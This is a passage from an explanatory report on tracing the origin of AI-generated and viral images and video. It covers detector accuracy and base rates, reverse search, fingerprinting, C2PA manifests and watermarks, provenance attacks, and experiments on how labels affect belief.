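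Tom's Hardware reports accuracy of 92% on uncompressed video, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50% compression. These are NVIDIA's own results, and accuracy combines missed fakes and wrongly flagged real videos into one figure. If half of the test videos were synthetic, a detector would have 82% accuracy whether it caught 92% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 28% of the real videos, or caught 72% and wrongly flagged 8%. NVIDIA describes the product as deliberately "biased toward false positives over false negatives", which makes the first case more likely.

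There is little independent evidence on how well NVIDIA's detector works. EBU Spotlight had "mixed results" with the demonstration version. Liu and colleagues tested WaveRep, the method from a research paper that NVIDIA (2026) cites as a reference for its detector, but not the detector itself. WaveRep's collapse after five re-encodings is a reason to test the product on reposted videos before relying on it, but the product may not fail in the same way, because NVIDIA may have changed the method or trained it on compressed footage.

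### Which generator made it?

A classifier can also try to identify which generator made a piece of media, by scoring each generator in its training data and reporting the one with the highest score. Generators leave different traces. In tests by Liu and colleagues, most detectors' results varied widely from one generator to another. Three detectors rated videos from the generator Hunyuan 1.5 as more authentic than real ones, which suggests that they picked up something distinctive in those videos but scored it as a sign of authenticity.

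Naming the source is harder than recognising that an item is synthetic. A classifier can name only the generators whose output it was trained on, so it will misname a new one unless it has an "unknown" option. The classifier that Bulychev and colleagues trained to recognise watermarking methods had the same limitation. One company's model may also run inside another company's app, and a person can make a still image with one tool and animate it with another. Compression can remove the small differences between two generators' outputs while leaving enough evidence to show that the item is synthetic.

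Much less is known about how often classifiers identify the right generator. The tests by Liu, Yu, Chrysidis, Lin and their colleagues measured only whether detectors could separate synthetic items from authentic ones. Yu and colleagues would not infer the generator from visual style alone when they compiled their collection. An investigator should treat a suggested generator, such as Seedance2 for the ship video, as a lead rather than an attribution.

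### What a flag is worth

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 2% are synthetic. Its classifier catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of authentic ones. It flags 180 of the 200 synthetic items, but also 490 of the 9,800 authentic ones. Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

The false positives outnumber the correct flags because there are 49 times as many authentic items as synthetic ones. If the platform automatically labelled everything the classifier flagged, nearly three-quarters of its labels would be wrong. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged items would be synthetic.

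The same tool is more useful on items that already look suspect, because more of them are synthetic. Chrysidis and colleagues give a rough idea of the share. They examined about 66,000 image posts on X that users had reported as misleading in a Community Note, the platform's crowdsourced form of fact-checking. About 16% of the images were AI-generated. The table shows what share of flags would be correct for the classifier in the example and for one with GPT-5-mini's error rates on the images from X:

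| Share of checked items that are synthetic | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | Catches 55%, wrongly flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 7% |
| 16% | 78% | 42% |
| 50% | 95% | 79% |

If 16% of the misleading images an investigator checked were synthetic, most of GPT-5-mini's flags would still be wrong, given its error rates. The share is that low because most of the misleading images in the study were real photographs with false captions. An investigator might put the chance that an item is synthetic at 50% only after finding other evidence, such as the account's history of posting AI clips.

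That other evidence should be independent of what the classifier measures. If an editor suspects a video because it is grainy and keeps losing focus, the classifier may flag it for the same reason, and its flag then adds little. Agreement between two classifiers is also weaker evidence than it seems if they make the same mistakes. In the test by Yu and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the models in each of three families missed the same 96 of the 600 fakes.

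GamesBeat's *Nvidia AI helps newsrooms detect fake videos* describes NVIDIA's detector as a way to decide which clips to review first, not as a replacement for verification. That use suits a tool with many false positives, because a newsroom that reviews an authentic clip loses some time, while a platform that labels it AI-generated may discredit a real event.

### The case for using classifiers anyway

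Watermarks and manifests help only if somebody added them before the file spread, and anyone who runs an open-source generator on their own computer can avoid both. A classifier can still test that output, as well as images made before companies began marking them and screenshots of deleted posts.

Different kinds of classifiers can also catch some of the fakes that others miss. All ten of the specialised visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested missed the same 94 fakes, but Gemini, a multimodal model, caught 45 of them. One of the ten detectors, B-Free, caught 79 fakes that Gemini missed. Flagging an image whenever either of two tools flags it is a poor way to combine them, because the result includes both tools' false positives. When Yu and colleagues paired visual detectors with multimodal models this way, only 35 of 80 pairs had higher balanced accuracy than the multimodal model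 alone.

Liu and colleagues expect detection without marks to reach a limit eventually. If a generated video matched real footage in both its fine statistics and its meaning, a classifier would have nothing to find. Today's generators don't yet match real footage in every respect, since WaveRep had an AUC of 0.93 on new videos before re-encoding. For now, an investigator can often get a more reliable result by finding a less damaged copy.

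## Can investigators trace copies back to the first upload?

A search for a less damaged copy can also show that an item was online by a certain date and which accounts had posted it. Investigators can often move that date weeks or months earlier, but they can rarely prove that they have found the first upload. Even if they find it, the account that posted it may not belong to the person who made the item.

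### Working backwards from a copy

A reverse image search compares a picture with those a search engine has collected from the web and returns pages that contain the same or similar pictures. These engines generally accept only still images, so for a video the investigator extracts frames and searches for each. Frames from several scenes work better than one, because someone may have joined clips from different sources. Cropping out added captions and logos also helps, because they can bring up unrelated pictures with the same design. Each engine covers different pages, so a search that fails on one may succeed on another.

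The investigator then has to date each copy. The date on a post is a starting point, but some platforms let users backdate posts, and a web page may be older than the picture on it. A capture of the page in a public archive is stronger evidence, because the archive records the date itself.

A link to a post can also reveal when the post was created. Many platforms build each post's ID number partly from the time of creation. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), which draws on metadata from 225,000 posts, reports evidence that TikTok does the same. Dividing a TikTok ID by 2³² gives the time in seconds since the start of 1970, so a post numbered 7,600,000,000,000,000,000 would date from 27 January 2026. This works even after the user has deleted the video, as long as somebody kept the link.

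When the dates are missing or doubtful, the pictures may show the order in which the copies were made. Suppose an investigator has three copies of a picture of a flooded street. Copy A shows the whole street, copy B shows only the left half, and copy C shows the same half with a news logo in the corner. Someone could have made B by cropping A, and C by adding a logo to B, but reversing either edit would mean inventing the missing parts. Compression gives a similar clue, because each re-encoding discards detail that later copies can't recover. These clues are weaker than they used to be because AI tools can now extend a cropped picture, fill in the area under a logo and sharpen a blurry copy, so the widest and clearest version may be the newest.

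*Detecting Changes in Crowdsourced Social Media Images* (2023) describes a way to automate some of this work. The software runs a reverse image search, sorts the versions by upload time and arranges them in a tree. But the order of uploads doesn't always match the order of edits, since an edited picture can go viral before the photographer posts the original.

### Why the earliest copy found may not be the first

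An item must be at least as old as the earliest copy found. The claim that this copy was the first is much less certain, because a single older copy would disprove it. In the ship and wave case, the caption on the March copy already called the clip viral, which suggests that older copies existed.

Older copies of a clip can go missing when posts are deleted. Deleted posts eventually drop out of search results, and an archive has only the pages that a person or program saved in time. Copies sent by private message are also hard to find. People can forward a clip through thousands of chats without creating a web page that a search engine could index, and if the app uses end-to-end encryption, even the company that runs it can't read the messages. The first person to post the clip publicly may then look like its source. Closed groups and sites that require a login cause the same problem.

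Some public activity is also hard to search. According to *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), TikTok's data service for researchers doesn't include reposts in video search results, so researchers have to look them up one account at a time.

### Matching copies with fingerprints

A platform with billions of files can't compare each new upload with all of them pixel by pixel, so it compares perceptual fingerprints. One simple method shrinks a picture to eight rows of nine grey squares. It records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives eight bits per row and 64 in total. Resizing or mild compression hardly changes these bits. Other methods break the picture down into waves or use a trained model.

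Suppose a picture on a news site and a copy from a chat app have these fingerprints, in a notation where each character stands for four bits:

| Picture | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| News site | f0e1c3870f1e3c78 |
| Chat app | 70e1c3870f1e3c7b |

The first character differs by one bit and the last by two, so the codes differ in 3 of their 64 bits. If the software allows up to 10 differing bits, it reports a match.

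Two unrelated pictures can also match by chance (a collision). If the bits in their codes were as random as coin tosses, the codes would usually differ in about 32 places, and the chance of 10 or fewer differences would be about one in 100 million. A search of ten billion pictures would then return about 100 unrelated ones. Real pictures probably collide more often, because many share a basic layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground.

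Young and colleagues recommend that people review possible matches, which makes fingerprinting more expensive. Ten billion 64-bit codes take up only 80 gigabytes, but reviewers need to see the pictures, and thumbnails of 10 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes. Video requires more storage, since a system may store a code for every frame as well as codes for the soundtrack. A company that later changes its fingerprinting method may also be unable to convert the old codes.

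Reviewers are also needed because fingerprints ignore small changes, even important ones. Replacing one face in a crowd, for example, may leave the fingerprint almost the same. An attacker can also alter a picture imperceptibly so that it no longer matches its copies, or so that it matches a different picture. Longer fingerprints make this harder but require more computing and storage.

Fingerprints of whole pictures also miss many altered copies, and they usually can't find an object that someone has cut out and pasted into a different scene. On TikTok, people who reuse a video often add text, zoom in or fill the space around it, and *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* warns that this undermines methods that look for duplicate segments. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints are useful for manual investigation but can't authenticate a file with high confidence.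 This limit also applies when a fingerprint leads to a lost manifest.

### Reconstructing a picture's family tree

A fingerprint match shows that two copies are related, but not which came first. To work out the order, researchers build a provenance graph, with an arrow from each picture to any version that someone made directly from it. A picture can have several parents, for example if somebody pastes a shark from one photograph into another.

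Moreira, Bharati and colleagues (2018), in *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale*, presented what they believed was the first fully automatic system for tracing copies back through millions of images. It matches small distinctive details instead of whole pictures, so it can find the source of a pasted object. They tested the search on 65 pictures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, hiding the related images among more than a million others. On average, the top 50 results contained 90.7% of the related images.

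The system was much worse at determining the order of the copies. The researchers tested this on Reddit's "Photoshop battles", in which users alter one another's pictures and the comment threads show who edited what. The system draws arrows from each picture to the versions made from it, and its score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it drew every correct arrow and no others. Even when the researchers supplied only related pictures, their best method for drawing arrows scored 0.037. Many edits are reversible, so if one copy is brighter than another, the pixels may not show which was made from the other.

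Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis*, used compression to infer which picture came from which. When someone edits a JPEG and saves it again, the new file has traces of two compressions, while its source has traces of only one. On 171 of the Reddit graphs, this method raised the arrow score to 0.263 when the researchers supplied the related pictures.

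The complete system, which also had to find the related pictures, scored up to 0.587, but its score fell to 0.401 without the relationships already stored in its database. The Reddit pictures it started from had an average of 44 direct relatives each, so they were near the centre of their family trees. An investigator tracing a viral picture is more likely to start with a distant copy and no stored relationships.

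Social platforms make the problem harder because they compress both the original and the edited version on upload, which can hide the difference between one compression and two. Platforms also routinely resize files, and in tests by Lai and colleagues, resizing made it harder to determine which version came from the other. The Reddit results show that software can find candidates for a person to examine, but they don't show that it can reliably identify the original on today's platforms.

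Metadata can help sort copies. *Determining modified versions of social media images* (He, Umair and colleagues, 2025) grouped versions of the same image with about 95% accuracy by looking for inconsistencies in their metadata. Grouping versions is easier than putting them in order, and many platforms strip the metadata the method needs.

A publisher can spare investigators some of this guesswork by recording a picture's history in advance. The watermark in *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* labels each region of a picture with the last revision in which the publisher approved a change to that region. After three reissues, the detector read these labels with a median accuracy of 93%. The method works only on pictures that the publisher marked, which excludes most viral images.

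### Which platform processed the file?

A copy may show which platforms it has passed through, because platforms compress and package files differently. *TrueFake* (2025) is a collection of real and synthetic images, including 60,000 that researchers shared on Facebook, X and Telegram. Telegram always used a JPEG quality setting of 85, while Facebook's varied from 61 to 92 depending on the picture. In video, the clues include the container, the part of a file that organises its pictures and sound. *Authentication and integrity of smartphone videos through multimedia container structure analysis* (2024) examined 2,598 videos shared on social networks and reports that every network and messaging app inserted its own structure except Flickr, which left the original unchanged.

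These traces can provide a useful lead. If a video on X has traces of WhatsApp, the person who posted it may have received it in a private chat, so searching X for an earlier post would probably be a waste of time.

Platforms update their software, however, and the traces change. Magistri, Baracchi and colleagues (2024), in *Continual learning for adaptive social network identification*, trained a model to recognise images from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and WhatsApp, using collections released in 2015, 2016, 2021 and 2023. They treated each platform's images in each collection as a separate version, 15 in all, and compared ways of keeping the model up to date:

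| How the researchers updated the model | Correct platform | Correct platform and version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on all old and new images | 87.8% | 66.3% |
| Kept only statistical summaries of old images | 73.7% | 51.9% |
| Trained on each new collection without keeping anything from the old ones | 43.0% | 12.0% |

A model further trained only on new images lost its ability to recognise older ones. This is a serious problem for investigators because a viral picture may have passed through a platform years ago. Identifying the platform's version would help to date a copy, but even the best model misidentified the version a third of the time.

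Reconstructing a file's whole route is harder than identifying the last platform it passed through. *Primary and Secondary Social Media Source Identification* (2021) describes a system designed to identify both the last platform and the one before it. The test images had passed through at most two services, fewer than many viral pictures do.

None of these tests shows how accurate the methods are on platforms in December 2026. The newest images in the study by Magistri and colleagues come from a 2023 collection, and its four platforms did not include TikTok. An investigator can upload a known file to a platform today and compare the traces, but this won't show how the platform processed files when the viral copy first appeared.

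The way a video file is packaged can point to the tool that made it. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), a classifier used this packaging to identify which of six models had produced each file. It was right 83.9% of the time on raw files but only 45.3% after researchers re-encoded them all in the same way. Guessing would have been right 16.7% of the time. Since platforms re-encode most uploads, this method is much more useful to someone who has the original download.

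Platform traces don't identify the account that shared an image. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) compared copies of the same images shared from two profiles. On every network tested, the two copies had identical pixels, so the platforms weren't hiding an account number in the picture.

### What company records can add

To identify an account, investigators usually need records that companies don't publish. A generator's log may connect an output with a user, a prompt and a time. The company first has to work out which output the viral copy came from, for example by reading a number in the watermark or comparing the copy with stored fingerprints. Investigators may find nothing if the company didn't keep the log or the user ran an open-source model on their own computer.

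A platform's log may contain the time of an upload, the email address and phone number for the account, and an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. It may also cover deleted posts and private accounts that a public search can't reach. Police can use a subpoena or other court order to make a company hand over these records, but an order can't recover data the company has already deleted. If the company or the user is in another country, police may also need help from authorities there. Police still need the public search to find out which company to ask and which account to ask about.

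Even a complete record may not identify a person. Several people can share an IP address, and a user can hide theirs with a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer. People also share accounts, steal them and register them under false names. A prompt record shows which account requested an image, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. Investigators therefore need other evidence to connect a person to both the account and the act.

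### One suspect identified, others not

In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. According to Fortune (2024), some teachers received it by email before it reached social media, so a search for the earliest public post would have missed the emails.

The email gave detectives an account to investigate. ABC 17 News reports that they subpoenaed Google and obtained the IP address used to create a Gmail account. They traced the address to a relative of the school's athletic director, and the account's recovery phone number to the athletic director himself. If they had relied on the IP address alone, they might have suspected the wrong family member.

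Two forensic experts examined the recording. One found traces of AI-generated content with later human editing, and the other, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Neither finding identified a generator or a person. Police also had a possible motive for the athletic director, because the principal had raised concerns about his work and alleged misuse of school funds. GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school* reports that, according to police, the athletic director had used the school's internet to search for AI tools. Police arrested and charged him that April. The Google records connected him to the email account, but the alleged searches were more direct evidence that he had made the recording.

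Police had less success in several cases of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that police struggled to identify or prosecute suspects. Victims said X had not answered requests, and some of the users were anonymous or overseas.

| Evidence | Pikesville recording | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Generating tool | Not named by either expert | Grok |
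| Company records | Google supplied account details | Victims reported unanswered requests to X |
| Link to a person | Recovery phone number, possible motive, alleged searches for AI tools | Anonymous or overseas users in some cases |
| Result | Arrest and charges | Police struggled to identify or prosecute suspects |

Police in the Grok cases knew which tool had made the images, often the hardest thing to establish about a viral picture, but not who had used it. The Maryland detectives made more progress without naming the tool, because they had an account to ask about, a company that supplied its records, and a suspect with a known connection to the victim.

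## What claims about origin can be guaranteed when the methods are combined?

Investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence, and software can run several tests on the same file. In early 2026, Young and colleagues at Microsoft published a study of what a checker could conclude from different combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint results. Only an exact copy of a signed file gave high confidence about its origin, and most viral copies aren't exact.

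### Sixty combinations and two routes

In a favourable case, an AI service generates a picture, signs a manifest for it and adds a watermark containing an ID number. It also stores a copy of the manifest, which a checker can look up using either the ID or the picture's fingerprint. Later, somebody gives the checker a copy of the picture from the internet.

The manifest may be missing, or it may be present with a hash that either matches the file or doesn't. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five possible results each. The checker may find nothing or be unable to run the test. If it does find a watermark or a similar fingerprint, this may lead to a stored manifest with the right hash, to one with the wrong hash, or to no manifest at all. Multiplying these possibilities gives 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60:

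| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations listed | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 22 | 2 |
| Present, but the hash doesn't match | 22 | 2 |
| Present, and the hash matches | 16 | 16 |

Of the other 40 combinations, 28 give low confidence at best, and in 12 the checker can't conclude anything about origin.

The researchers listed 60 possible sets of results without running the checks on real files. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* incorrectly describes these as combinations of methods that the team tested. Some sets of results are also much more common than others, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no useful result until more companies use C2PA.

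All 20 high-confidence combinations depend on one of two routes. In the manifest route, the file has a valid manifest from a trusted signer and the hash matches. The checker can stop there because the watermark and fingerprint results make no difference, so all 16 combinations in the last row succeed.

The watermark route handles files whose manifest is missing or doesn't match, perhaps because someone replaced it. The checker reads the ID in the watermark, retrieves the stored manifest and compares its hash with the file's. Four combinations succeed this way. A fingerprint can't take the watermark's place, because Young and colleagues never treat a fingerprint match as enough for high confidence.

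Both routes require a matching hash because a watermark can survive an edit. If someone rewrites the slogan on a banner in an AI-generated picture of a rally, the watermark may still lead to the original manifest, but the hash no longer matches. The checker can then tell only that an earlier version probably came from the service. Even a matching fingerprint wouldn't rule out a changed slogan.

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study, presents the watermark route as a way to validate a "broader volume" of media. This route helps when software deletes a manifest but leaves the rest of the file unchanged. But neither route works for most copies on social media, because re-encoding changes the hash. Platforms would have to sign their own compressed copies for those copies to be validated.

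Young and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. OpenAI's checker, by contrast, reports a SynthID watermark even when there is no manifest. For a viral picture, Microsoft's approach would often leave the public with no result when a watermark could have provided useful information. A tool could instead report exactly what the weaker result shows, for example that some version of the picture had passed through OpenAI's tools.

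### The assumption of a secure service

High confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and nobody has altered the statements in its manifest. To conclude that those statements are also accurate, Young and colleagues assume that a trustworthy company generated and signed the file in a secure online service. The staff of such a service have good reason to keep it working properly, and outsiders can't easily interfere with it.

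A personal computer offers much less protection because its owner can replace or modify almost any program, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware can stop someone from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Phones are safer, since Android and iOS can detect whether someone has bypassed the system's restrictions. Young and colleagues conclude that an offline camera can't provide high confidence without a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that other programs can't tamper with.

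The guarantee is therefore strongest for pictures from online AI services and weakest for photographs, although journalists often most need to prove that a photograph is real. Young and colleagues still consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy defence against a claim that a real picture is fake. That defence depends heavily on the camera, as the Nikon fault showed.

Golaszewski and colleagues are more sceptical and advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They point out that its conformance program sets no security requirements for validators. Their assessment is compatible with Microsoft's, which describes what a well-run system could establish. Theirs describes what existing tools do, so it is the better guide for someone checking a file today.

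Microsoft also has an interest in the standard, which it helped create. The Decoder reports that the company made no binding commitment to follow the study's recommendations. Hany Farid, who was not involved in the study, thought industry-wide adoption would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, though skilled individuals and governments could still get around the checks.

### Reversal attacks

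People can also use provenance tools to deceive. In what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone makes an authentic item look synthetic or a synthetic one look authentic.

In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young imagines an authentic photograph of a sporting event where 80% of the crowd supports the home team. An away fan who wants to dismiss the crowd as fake uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to one person in the corner. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture and adds its watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark may then label the whole picture AI-generated, which seems to confirm the fan's claim that the crowd is fake.

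This attack requires no forgery or technical skill, and every record can be accurate. But a short label doesn't distinguish a trivial edit from a fabricated crowd. OpenAI says a positive result from its checker means that content was "generated by, or exported from" its tools, so the result alone doesn't show how much of a picture AI made. The AI-sharpened photograph of the US pilot in Kuwait caused the same confusion, probably without any intention to deceive.

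Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original. The manifest holds these details, so they may be unavailable if a platform has removed it. A checker could use the watermark to retrieve a stored manifest, but the hash wouldn't match a re-encoded copy. A checker that displayed only high-confidence results would then show nothing, and the away fan would have no label to cite.

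To make a synthetic picture look authentic, an attacker could remove its manifest and watermark, take a screen capture, and sign the capture with a certificate stolen from someone's device. They could also add a signed statement that a camera took the picture. The signature would look valid until the theft was reported and the checker's list of trusted signers was updated, after which the checker could reject the picture. Adam Horshack obtained a similar result from the Nikon camera without stealing a certificate.

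Changing a date can also mislead people, for example by making an old disaster seem current. Ordinary photo metadata has no signature, so anyone can edit it. Microsoft proposes that checkers ignore unsigned metadata.

A related trick exploits detection classifiers. An attacker uses an AI generator to make a close imitation of a real photograph. A classifier correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as proof that the original is fake. An earlier copy of the original would help expose the trick, if investigators notice that there are two different pictures.

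### When a valid manifest and a watermark disagree

Microsoft's procedure stops once it has validated a manifest, so it would miss a watermark that contradicted the manifest. None of the study's 60 combinations covers a file with a valid manifest and a watermark that leads to a different manifest. If the watermark's ID is missing from the registry, the study still rates the file as high-confidence.

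*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* shows how easily such files can arise. The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a downloadable image model, and marked them with Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark. They signed one set of copies with a manifest that declared the images AI-generated. They signed another set with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin, which is optional under the C2PA standard.

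Both manifests were cryptographically valid. The public Content Credentials Verify site displayed the image as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one. The site didn't check the watermark. It warned only that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate, and a certificate from a trusted issuer would have avoided that warning.

The researchers then tested a joint check that flags any image with both an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI use. They also compressed the marked images, cropped them slightly or simulated screenshots of them before signing them with the misleading manifest. The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. Even in the most damaged image, the detector read about 90% of the watermark's bits correctly, above the 75% threshold.

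This is good evidence that a checker can find contradictions when both signals are intact. But the researchers signed the images after processing them, whereas platforms usually process images that someone has already signed. That processing would often remove the manifest, leaving nothing to compare with the watermark. The researchers also used only one watermark, which they added themselves, and didn't test signed photographs from real cameras. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer's image.

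A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is misleading. All the contradictory images in the paper's experiment were fakes, which it calls authenticated fakes, but a real photograph with a valid camera manifest and a forged watermark would produce the same result. *Reject and Report* (2026) describes how a forger can copy certain watermarks onto any picture using only one marked image and a substitute model. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the evidence for tracing images and video, recommend recording a conflict as a separate finding. An investigator can then look for an earlier copy or ask the photographer for the original file, without having to trust the signal with the more confident result.

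### Generators that add no mark

Even a perfect joint check finds nothing if the generator added neither a manifest nor a watermark. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 AI image systems and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19. Nearly all the companies that ran their own models and apps added marks. The output of many services built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs had no detectable mark.

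Marking has since become more common, at least among the popular tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September 2026. The 2025 figure is therefore probably too low for the best-known services today, but the newer test provides little evidence about obscure apps or models that people run themselves.

Open-weight models are especially hard to cover. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model without the developer. If separate software adds the watermark, a user can disable watermarking by deleting one line of code, according to *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026). The researchers who created the contradictory files turned off Stable Diffusion XL's built-in watermark before adding their own.

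That 2026 paper proposes training the watermark into the weights, so that there is no separate watermarking step for users to remove. But users can also change the weights by training the model further. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested this on text models and found that a watermark in the weights was detectable in 70% of outputs after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500. The detector wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked text, a rate far too high for routine screening. Image models may behave differently, but the result suggests that training a watermark into the weights does not guarantee that it will stay there.

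Adding a second kind of mark doesn't close this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that OpenAI combines the two only for its own products.

### How much a missing mark tells an investigator

The losses at each stage compound. If 60% of synthetic items receive a mark at creation, 80% of those marks survive online, and detectors read 90% of the surviving marks, then investigators can identify about 43% of synthetic items (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432).

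Suppose an investigator has 1,000 items, of which 300 are synthetic, and authentic items never show a mark. The detectors identify about 130 of the synthetic items. They find no mark on the other 170 or on any of the 700 authentic ones. Of these 870 items, 170 are synthetic, so finding no mark only lowers the chance that an item is synthetic from 30% to about 20%.

These percentages are illustrative, but changing them shows which stage matters most:

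| Marked at creation | Marks that survive | Survivors that detectors read | Synthetic items identified | Chance that an item with no detected mark is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% | 20% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 14% | 27% |

In this example, marking 90% of synthetic items would help slightly more than making every existing mark permanent and readable. The last row better models deliberate deception, since people who want to hide an item's origin can choose tools that don't mark their output. In that case, finding no mark would lower the chance that an item is synthetic by only three percentage points.

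The assumption that authentic items never show a mark is also too generous. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Google's guidance, the detector can very rarely find a watermark in unmarked content. Authentic items can also show a mark because of trivial AI edits or forgery. If 1% of the 700 authentic items showed a mark for any of these reasons, seven of about 137 positive results (5%) would be wrong. A positive result would still be strong evidence, but not a guarantee.

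An investigator can run a classifier on the 870 items with no detected mark. If the classifier had the same error rates as GPT-5-mini on images from X, it would flag about 94 of the 170 synthetic items and 105 of the 700 authentic ones. A flag would raise the chance that an item is synthetic from 20% to about 47%.

The real figure could be lower, because the calculation assumes that the classifier works equally well whether or not an item has lost its watermark. Heavy compression can destroy both the watermark and the traces a classifier uses. Jia and colleagues warn that tests that seem independent can fail together in this way. A signed record from a generator and an eyewitness's own video of the same event are less likely to share a weakness.

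### The strongest evidence for each claim

Even combined, the methods can strictly guarantee only that a particular key signed a file's protected bytes. If a secure online generator holds that key, the signature nearly guarantees two further conclusions: that AI generated or edited the item, and which tool was involved. For a re-encoded copy, both conclusions are only probable.

The other claims depend on evidence outside the file. A complete platform log could establish who first uploaded an item to that platform, but not whether it had appeared elsewhere. A generator's records can link an item to an account, though linking it to a person requires other evidence. Jia and colleagues recommend stopping at the narrowest attribution the evidence supports, such as naming the service when nothing identifies the user.

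| Claim | Strongest available evidence | Conditions | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item is synthetic | A generator's valid manifest with a matching hash | A secure online service made and signed the file, nobody has re-encoded it, and the manifest shows how much AI changed | The manifest is missing, or a trivial AI edit makes a real photograph look synthetic |
| A particular tool made it | The tool's valid manifest, or its watermark if the copy has been re-encoded | The company marks its output, and the investigator has the right detector | The tool adds no mark, or someone forges one |
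| A particular account posted it first | Platform upload logs, supported by dated copies in public archives | The platforms kept their logs and will share them, and the search includes the place where the item first appeared | An older copy was in a private chat or has been deleted |
| A particular person is responsible | Company account records, together with separate evidence of what the person did | Investigators can obtain the records and connect the person to both the account and the act | The account is shared, stolen or anonymous, or the person who posted the item didn't make it |
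| What it depicts is false | Independent evidence about the event, such as other footage or satellite images | The post makes a specific claim that someone can check | People treat signs of AI as proof that the event never happened, or a valid manifest as proof that it did |

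## How do people judge content when labels are missing or unreliable?

Few people who see a viral picture check its manifest or run a detector. They see a post with a short label or, more often, no label. Experiments show that people draw conclusions from both the presence and the absence of a label, and these conclusions often go beyond what the label states.

### Belief in the claim

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw one of several labels below the image. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

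Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, a plain "AI-Generated" label reduced belief by only 0.14 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile.

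All the posts in that study were misleading, so a participant who distrusted anything with a label would have seemed well informed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that avoided this problem by including true claims as well as false ones. The 1,354 participants, from the US and the EU, all judged the same 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with real and AI-generated images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw labelling that was wrong for a third of the posts.

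Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true.

The researchers also calculated how well people distinguished true claims from false ones, using the formula *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of true claims that a person judged true, *F* is the share of false claims they judged true, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is small and barely statistically significant, but there is no sign that labels improved people's judgement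 overall.

Most of the misleading image posts that Chrysidis and colleagues examined on X used real photographs with false captions. In the survey, labels made this kind of post more believable. The shortcut would work better in a feed where most false claims came with labelled AI images.

Many participants also doubted correct labels. In the group whose labels were all accurate, 67.3% thought they had noticed an unlabelled AI image, and 48.9% thought a real image had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have prompted these doubts.

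### Sharing and trust in the source

People may believe a post less and still be willing to share it. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-Generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by −0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, neither distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", did reduce willingness to share.

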